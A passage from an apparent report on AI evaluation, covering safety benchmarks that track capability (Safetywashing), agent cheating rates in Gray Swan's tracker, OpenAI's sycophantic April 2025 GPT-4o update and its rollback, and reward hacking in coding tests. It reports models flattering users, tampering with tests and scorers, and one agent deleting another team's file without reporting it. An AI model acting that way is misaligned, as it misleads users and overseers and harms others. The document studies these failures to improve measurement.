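| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. That plateau was a useful warning, because the medical model's results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward, the panel's scores and the HealthBench results all rose together, and a developer would normally conclude that the training had worked.

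Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare whole answers from before and after this medical training run, which had looked successful. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

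These verdicts also come from language models, which may share biases, and the team did only one training run per combination of judge and subject. But the rubrics are a plausible explanation, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and less than 9% for being correct or avoiding faults. The panel's members came from three companies and had taken no part in the training, but they shared the rubrics' errors when they graded with the same rubrics as the training judge.

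## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability, 2024 to 2026

Developers also test new models on safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model repeats common misconceptions, recognizes wrongdoing or resists misuse, among other things. A model that has only become better at reading, remembering and reasoning will score higher on many of these benchmarks at once. General capability is then a common cause of the gains, as answer length and a habit of writing code were in earlier examples. Because the tasks have little in common, improvement on all of them looks more convincing than agreement among judges who grade with the same rubric. General capability is also harder to correct for than the earlier causes, because developers usually want it too.

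### One factor behind many benchmarks

Suppose five models take three capability benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 60% | −2.45 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 75% | 0 |
| C | 60% | 50% | 65% | 0 |
| D | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| E | 80% | 60% | 80% | +2.45 |

The last column comes from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize correlated measurements. The analyst first rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 7 points on knowledge, where the models differ less, count as much as 14 points on mathematics. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most between models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Here every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7, so all three get the same weight, 0.577.

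The capability score has a variance of 2.4, and the three rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so one number captures 80% of the variation. It captures none of the differences between B, C and D, each of which beats the other two at one subject. In general, if b benchmarks all correlate with each other at ρ, the first component captures this share of the variance:

(1 + (b − 1)ρ) / b

### The Safetywashing study

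In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method to find out how many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models, ranging from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, using 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning. The average correlation between these benchmarks was 0.675. At that correlation, the formula predicts that the first component will capture 70% of the variance, and it captured 70.8%. Among 27 base models, which have had no chat training, it captured 78.3%.

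The team then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They called correlations below 0.4 low. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82.

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
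|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Questions for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Absence of social bias | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 0.29, 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
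| Ethical behavior in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Most of these scores also correlated with training compute, with a correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA. A developer could therefore raise such scores just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the team calls "safetywashing".

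It was hard to tell from a benchmark's name or description whether its scores would rise with general capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the text doesn't contain the answer and another where it does. The second set is largely a reading test, so its scores correlated with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the first. BBQ's designers included the second set only for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result. AdvGLUE tests robustness by adding typos and misleading phrases to ordinary language tasks. Its scores correlated with capability at 0.66, close to the 0.62 for the unaltered tasks.

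For *calibration*, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the reason is visible in the formula. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, is the sum of two terms:

average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence. Despite its worse calibration, it has a much lower (better) Brier score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure built from the first term alone correlated at only 0.20.

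The exact correlations are uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.64, so some benchmarks in the "low" group may belong in the other group. Many of the models also come from the same few families, so the effective sample is smaller than 26. The correlations around 0.8 are much less uncertain. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

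### What a rise on these benchmarks is worth

Suppose a company trains a larger model, adds a new round of safety training, and sees scores improve on TruthfulQA, ETHICS and MT-Bench. If each score had a 97% chance of rising with effective safety training and a 90% chance of rising from greater capability alone, each gain has a likelihood ratio of 1.08. Even if the three gains were otherwise independent, together they would raise the probability that the safety training worked from 50% to only 56%.

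This weakness applies to comparisons between models of different capability. If the company compares two calibration techniques on one model whose answers stay the same, accuracy can't change, and the Brier score isolates calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that it helps much in practice. They describe how early research on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, and how later work gradually stopped using them. Once a benchmark is popular, researchers face strong pressure to raise the score by any means that works.

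Greater capability can itself make a model safer. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, and patients benefit whether the improvement came from safety training or a larger training run. A higher TruthfulQA score may accurately reflect that a new model repeats fewer misconceptions. The score's correlation with general capability undermines only the claim that safety training caused the improvement.

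Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems cause fewer accidents. They conclude that safety researchers should leave the problems that general progress will solve and work on the ones that will remain. But they reject the inference that overall risk falls when some safety properties improve, since the models that did better on TruthfulQA also tended to be more sycophantic and to know more about weapons. That seems right, although WMDP measures what a model knows about weapons, and a developer can still train a knowledgeable model to refuse dangerous requests.

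### Less agreement among the leading models of 2026

A sample of models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters makes a single factor look dominant, because nearly every benchmark separates the smallest models from the largest. The leading models of late 2026 are closer together, more like B, C and D in the example, and their individual strengths matter more.

The Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, averages nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 then had the highest overall score but led only three of the nine evaluations, while five other models led the remaining six. The research organization Epoch AI has its own index, which also scores subjects separately. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude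 Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Such differences make one overall score a cruder summary of the top models, which developers compare most often, though they don't show how much variance a single factor would explain across all current models.

A model can also score well on knowledge and poorly on admitting what it doesn't know within the same test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy. But Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, was 59%. A developer who reported only the accuracy as "truthfulness" would miss this, much as the Brier score can hide poor calibration.

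### Cheating rates and capability rankings

Whether an agent cheats seems at first to depend more on its disposition than its skill. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark in the tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and its headline figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

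The table shows five models' cheating rates alongside their mid-November scores on the Intelligence Index. The score for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Capability score | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Highest of all | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 0.8% |
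| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 1.1% |

Over a wide range of models, the two rankings broadly agree. These five strong models each cheated in at most 8% of runs. The four open-weight models tested, which are less capable than the leaders, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, at 62.8%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had placed it 12 points below Google's best model in September, on an earlier version of the index.

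Among the five, the agreement disappears, with a rank correlation of about −0.05 between capability and *not* cheating. Sol has the lowest capability score and almost the lowest cheating rate, while Neon scores 4 points higher on capability and cheats seven times as often. Grok 4.7 is a more striking exception. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in October Grok 4.7 beat Gemini 4 Carbon, then first on the Intelligence Index, at agentic knowledge work, but it cheated in 50.9% of runs in Gray Swan's test.

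At least near the top, a model's developer predicts its cheating rate better than its capability does. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Anthropic's own rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. These companies' safety training may well explain the results, but the figures can't separate its effect from other differences between companies and between model generations.

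With only five models, the table is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.9. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its advantage over Neon could be very small. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A low cheating rate also does not establish that a model is safe in general. In Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Averaging the two benchmarks into one safety score would lose the information that makes each of them useful.

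### Reporting the change that capability doesn't explain

A developer comparing *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from different points in its training, should report the capability change next to the safety change, and then estimate how much of the safety change is left. The usual method is to fit a line through earlier checkpoints that didn't have the new safety training:

expected safety score = a + b × capability score

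remaining change = actual safety score − expected safety score

Suppose five earlier checkpoints had capability scores of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54, and the fitted line is safety = 10 + capability. The last of them scored 64 on safety, which is on the line. The new checkpoint scores 57 on capability and 71 on safety. Of the 7-point gain in safety, 3 points are expected from the gain in capability, and 4 are left over.

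Those 4 points might still be noise. If individual checkpoints typically miss the line by 1 point, the 95% prediction interval for the new one is about ±6.1 points, because five checkpoints determine the line poorly and the new one lies beyond all of them. The remaining change could be anything from −2 to +10. With thirty earlier checkpoints spread over the same range, the interval shrinks to about ±2.5, and the 4 points fall outside it. Even that interval is too narrow if the checkpoints come from a single training run, because they tend to share the same quirks and so provide less information than thirty independent ones.

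The choice of capability score also affects the adjustment. In a comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on a safety benchmark that rises with capability, adjusting for Lee's overall scores would lower Astra's result, while adjusting for his software engineering scores would raise it. The Intelligence Index gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations, so adjusting a hallucination benchmark for it would remove a little of what the benchmark measures. Cheating can also distort capability scores. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that 22 frontier models passed 41.5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

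An adjustment can also remove a real benefit. If safety training teaches a model to check its facts, its accuracy may rise on knowledge benchmarks as well as on TruthfulQA, and the fitted line will attribute part of the TruthfulQA gain to capability. Developers should therefore publish the raw change along with the adjusted one.

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by training two versions from the same starting model, identical except for the safety training, and testing both on safety and capability. The difference between their scores is an estimate of the safety training's effect, including any effect on capability. One pair isn't enough to measure how much runs differ by chance, so developers need to repeat the comparison with several random seeds, which for a large model can cost more than the evaluation seems worth.

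## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests, April 2025

The company with the chat assistant is hypothetical, but OpenAI had a very similar experience in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after the new version did well in automated evaluations and a trial with users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds accounts from inside the company.

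### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI's engineers prepare an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating it. The April update included changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data.

One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the new reward probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

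OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but a made-up example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on each of two new signals. If the developers add one new signal with a weight of 20%, the flattering answer is still behind by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they add both at 20% each, it is ahead by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, and training favors flattery. Only a test that measures flattery in the combined model can reveal this.

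In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was easy to overoptimize. He also doubts that the two ratings are equally informative. People press thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, but it is much less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up, or why.

### The review before launch

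| Review step | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |
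| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed in the launch process | No result |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but these mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

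They also report that OpenAI used the A/B test to choose the model as well as to check it. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred one of these, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is best-of-n selection, with whole models in place of answers and user approval as the score. HH was still a candidate partly because of its good A/B result, so that result was weaker evidence of quality than it would have been for a version chosen another way.

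According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had a fairly specific warning. The warning may have come outside the formal review, in which case both accounts could be true.

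OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because some testers had doubts they couldn't quantify. It released the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers overruling the testers the company's biggest mistake. Lambert is more sympathetic, because new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down and he estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of other signals to consider. How much the testers' unease should have counted depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

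### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away about unearned flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company agreed that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback started on Monday, April 28, and took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

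The older version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't show that the current one is already too agreeable. Each update in a series could make the model slightly more sycophantic and still win its comparison.

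OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models earlier, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, the company had also said it would revise how it used feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction.

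### A shared error or a missing test

One reading of the episode is that user approval misled OpenAI twice, first as a training reward and then as a test. Both the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the A/B test relied on ChatGPT users judging answers to their own questions. The A/B metrics included those ratings, so training on them would tend to improve the A/B result whether or not the answers got better. On this reading, the reward and the A/B test provided little more evidence together than either did alone.

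Lambert quotes John Schulman, who co-wrote the gold-reward study, on a possible cause of the shared error. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who has just described a business plan is poorly placed to notice that the response is too kind.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give this idea partial support. They graded how far the responses in three sets of human preference data validated the user, then calculated how much more often people preferred the more validating response than the less validating one:

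| Dataset | Who chose between the responses | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, asked to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But of the datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like ChatGPT, and its users clearly favored validation when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has published the same analysis of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

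Other evidence counts against blaming user feedback for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that sycophancy arises mainly while models learn from large amounts of text and from example answers, and that preference training plays a secondary role. That may explain why nearly all assistants are somewhat sycophantic. It explains less well why one version of GPT-4o was so much worse than the last, since updates of this kind mostly change the later training, although that stage includes example answers, and new ones could have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with judges' grading criteria chosen for their tendency to reward agreement. After 1,000 steps, criteria that emphasized values such as empathy led to only 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down.

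Events after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 fit the first reading better. The new model was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. User engagement had favored the more sycophantic model in April and seemed to count against the less sycophantic GPT-5 in the autumn, although GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

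The shared error can't explain the offline evaluation results, though. A mathematics score does not depend on whether users enjoy flattery, and HH may well have been better at mathematics. Those evaluations contained too little about sycophancy to detect it. This is the second reading, in which OpenAI lacked a measurement and the correlation between its user metrics hardly mattered. OpenAI mostly explains the failure this way, saying that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough and its A/B tests lacked the right signals. Lambert also thinks the company made its training more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations. A decent sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem, however closely the thumbs ratings and A/B results agreed.

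But a missing test doesn't explain why OpenAI overruled the testers who noticed something was off. It did so because users liked the model. If the company had treated that approval as largely a repeat of what it had trained for, the case for overruling the testers would have been much weaker. The record supports the second reading, a missing test, as the reason OpenAI hadn't measured the problem. The first reading, that it mistook correlated gains for independent evidence, is a plausible reason it launched despite the warning. Wen and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that training can raise human approval without raising correctness.

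The published record is not enough to determine how large the shared error was. OpenAI has not disclosed the reward weights, the size of the A/B test, how clearly HH won it, or any numerical measure of HH's sycophancy. It described its diagnosis as an early assessment and has not reported an experiment that removes one change at a time. Retraining HH without the thumbs reward and repeating the A/B test would show how much of the users' approval came from that reward. It is also unclear how new the reward was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the thumbs in this way before, but in its first statement the company described teaching models with thumbs feedback as something it already did. More details may become public, since Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that a June 2026 subpoena from US state attorneys general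 covers model sycophancy and user engagement strategies.

### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes direct measurements of sycophancy, which the April review lacked. On fixed messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

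These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and the system card does not state whether the same grader produced the evaluation results. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler forms, which neither the offline nor the online figures would show. Outside evidence on a related question is encouraging. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists in which GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported a further 65 to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses to people in distress, after work with more than 170 mental health experts.

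A model can improve its sycophancy score by disagreeing with everyone, so Anthropic also reports the opposite error. Its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

The length of the conversation also makes a large difference. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is sure of something false and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth. The table gives the share of 100 conversations of each kind that had collapsed after 5 turns and after 25:

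| Model | False factual claims | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% → 65% | 0% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% → 74% | 9% → 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% → 92% | 30% → 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 97% | 41% → 62% |

A five-turn test would have suggested that GPT-5.6 Terra never gives in on stereotypes. Few real users are this persistent, and the factual figures include two to eight questions per model that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a test subject and the judge, which may have affected its own result, though its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of a model that gave in, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the cases they analyzed. Ignorance was therefore not the main problem, and a test of factual knowledge would not have revealed the weakness.

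In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory may matter more than OpenAI thought. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic, but the result suggests that evaluations without user history will understate sycophancy for people who use ChatGPT's memory.

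It is unclear whether models in general have become less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. It also found a slight upward trend since 2024, which was not statistically significant. A Stanford study, summarized by Gubailovsky on the Russian site TechInsider, found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had faded over time, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown.

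### Warnings and launches since

No developer appears to have publicly reported holding back a launch because testers felt a model was sycophantic or otherwise off. That is weak evidence about whether OpenAI has kept its promise, because a company that fixes a model before release has little reason to announce the fix.

The best-known recent delay had a different cause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August over cybersecurity concerns. When the company released GPT-6 Astra the following month, its *Safety overview* (2026) described an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The overview covers jailbreaks, unauthorized actions and the model's ability to evade monitoring, but does not mention sycophancy.

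## How to build a check that can disagree, as of 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI had many metrics, but none that would have fallen when GPT-4o became more flattering. A developer can look for such a gap before training starts by listing how each metric could rise while the target stays the same and identifying what the metrics have in common. The developer can then choose a check that works by a different mechanism and write down which result would stop the run.

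Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to write patches, or sets of changes to existing code, in response to requests. The company wants patches that the software's maintainers would accept and keep, but it rewards the assistant when a patch passes automated tests and a model judge approves it. The company also tracks the assistant's score on a public benchmark and how often users accept its patches.

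### How each number could rise by itself

| Metric | What decides the score | How it could rise without better code |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes | The code's behavior on chosen inputs | The tests cover only part of the request, or the assistant tampers with them |
| Judge's approval | A related model that reads the patch, the explanation and the test results | The assistant writes longer and more confident explanations |
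| Public benchmark | The code's behavior on chosen inputs | The training data contained the solutions, or the tests are incomplete |
| User acceptance | Users who read the explanation and skim the patch | The explanations become more persuasive |

Incomplete tests are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the request. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes, and the engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the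 broken ones.

It helps to ask how an agent could get a perfect score with the least effort. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a scoring program that rewarded an agent for finding relevant files but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning every file. Jarmak noticed this within a day and switched to a score that penalizes both missing and irrelevant files.

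Developers can block some of these routes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each of a coding model's patches in a separate environment, so that changes the model made to its own environment could not reach the test program. It also describes removing later changes from each project's history, since these might contain the solution.

### What the metrics share

The table also shows how much the company's four metrics overlap. The benchmark works the same way as the training tests, so it also fails to detect code that passes but is hard to maintain. The judge is given the test results and will tend to approve whatever passed. The judge and the users both read the assistant's explanation. The judge may also share the assistant's mistakes because the two models are related. If the company trained the judge on its users' past decisions, the judge's labels overlap with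 the users' labels too.

Hiding the explanation from the judge would remove one shared influence, but *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that model judges detect fewer reward hacks when they can't see the agent's written reasoning.

Jarmak defines independence by control: two signals are independent if whoever is optimizing one can't rewrite the other's rules, suppress its results or lower its threshold. This is necessary but not enough, because a judge that another department runs on another company's model may still score long explanations higher. The company doing the optimizing therefore also has to compare the two signals' errors.

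Psychologists had a similar problem with questionnaires. Someone who rates herself as both sociable and organized may simply like giving high ratings. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a matrix. Measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate well, and better than measurements of different traits, even those made by the same method.

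For the coding assistant, the traits could be correctness and readability, and the methods could be the model judge and human reviewers. With 200 patches, the correlations might be:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: readable | Reviewers: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: readable | 0.80 | | |
| Reviewers: correct | 0.40 | 0.33 | |
| Reviewers: readable | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The judge's scores for correctness and readability correlate with each other at 0.80, while the reviewers' correlate at only 0.30, so the judge's two scores seem to reflect a single overall assessment. The judge agrees moderately with the reviewers on correctness (0.40) and on readability (0.45), but its correctness score tracks the reviewers' correctness scores hardly better than their readability scores. If both of the judge's scores rise in training, the company should count them as roughly one piece of evidence.

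The company should recalculate the matrix on patches from the trained assistant, because training may have taught the assistant to make a good general impression.

### Anchors that work by another mechanism

A maintainer who reviews a patch without knowing who wrote it checks it very differently from a test suite. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, compared the two. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by models released in 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which.

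The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model as good as the human authors would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these were just untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

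These models are now old, and they could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer would, so the results are weak evidence of how good current assistants are. But the results do show that maintainers notice faults that tests miss, which is what the company needs from an anchor.

Another option is to use delayed outcomes, such as whether a patch is still in the software after 30 days. These don't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, but they arrive late and exist only for patches that somebody accepted. A company can partly make up for the missing outcomes by sending a random sample of rejected patches to reviewers. Jarmak built a system that blocks publication of results if an evaluator's scores stop correlating with 30-day survival, but it has never run on live data.

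### Audit tests in schools

When a school's reputation depends on one exam, teachers prepare students for that exam, and scores may rise faster than knowledge. For decades, American education researchers have checked such gains against an *audit test*, which covers the same subject but has no consequences, so nobody prepares for it.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a different one since. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, so 4.3 is the typical score of a child three months into fourth grade.

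| Year | Mathematics test | Consequences for schools | Median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test | Yes | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | No | 3.83 |

A district that watched only its current test would have seen six months of progress in three years. On the old test, students were about four months behind those of 1986. After adjusting for the two tests' different norms, Koretz and colleagues found that students scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. They also wrote their own test, which included open-ended questions, and equated it with the district's test in two other districts. Students scored seven months lower on this test than on the district's in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

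Low motivation on tests that didn't count is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers gave another group of students a second version of the district's current test, also without consequences, and the scores were within one month of the official ones. This result also shows why a close copy makes a poor audit. The second version had new questions but the same format and content, so it would have confirmed the inflated scores.

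The reading results were less clear, because in 1990 the median school did about equally well on the old and new tests. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, also objects that the district and the tests are anonymous and that there is little other evidence. The objection about anonymity is fair, because nobody can repeat the study without knowing which district and tests were used.

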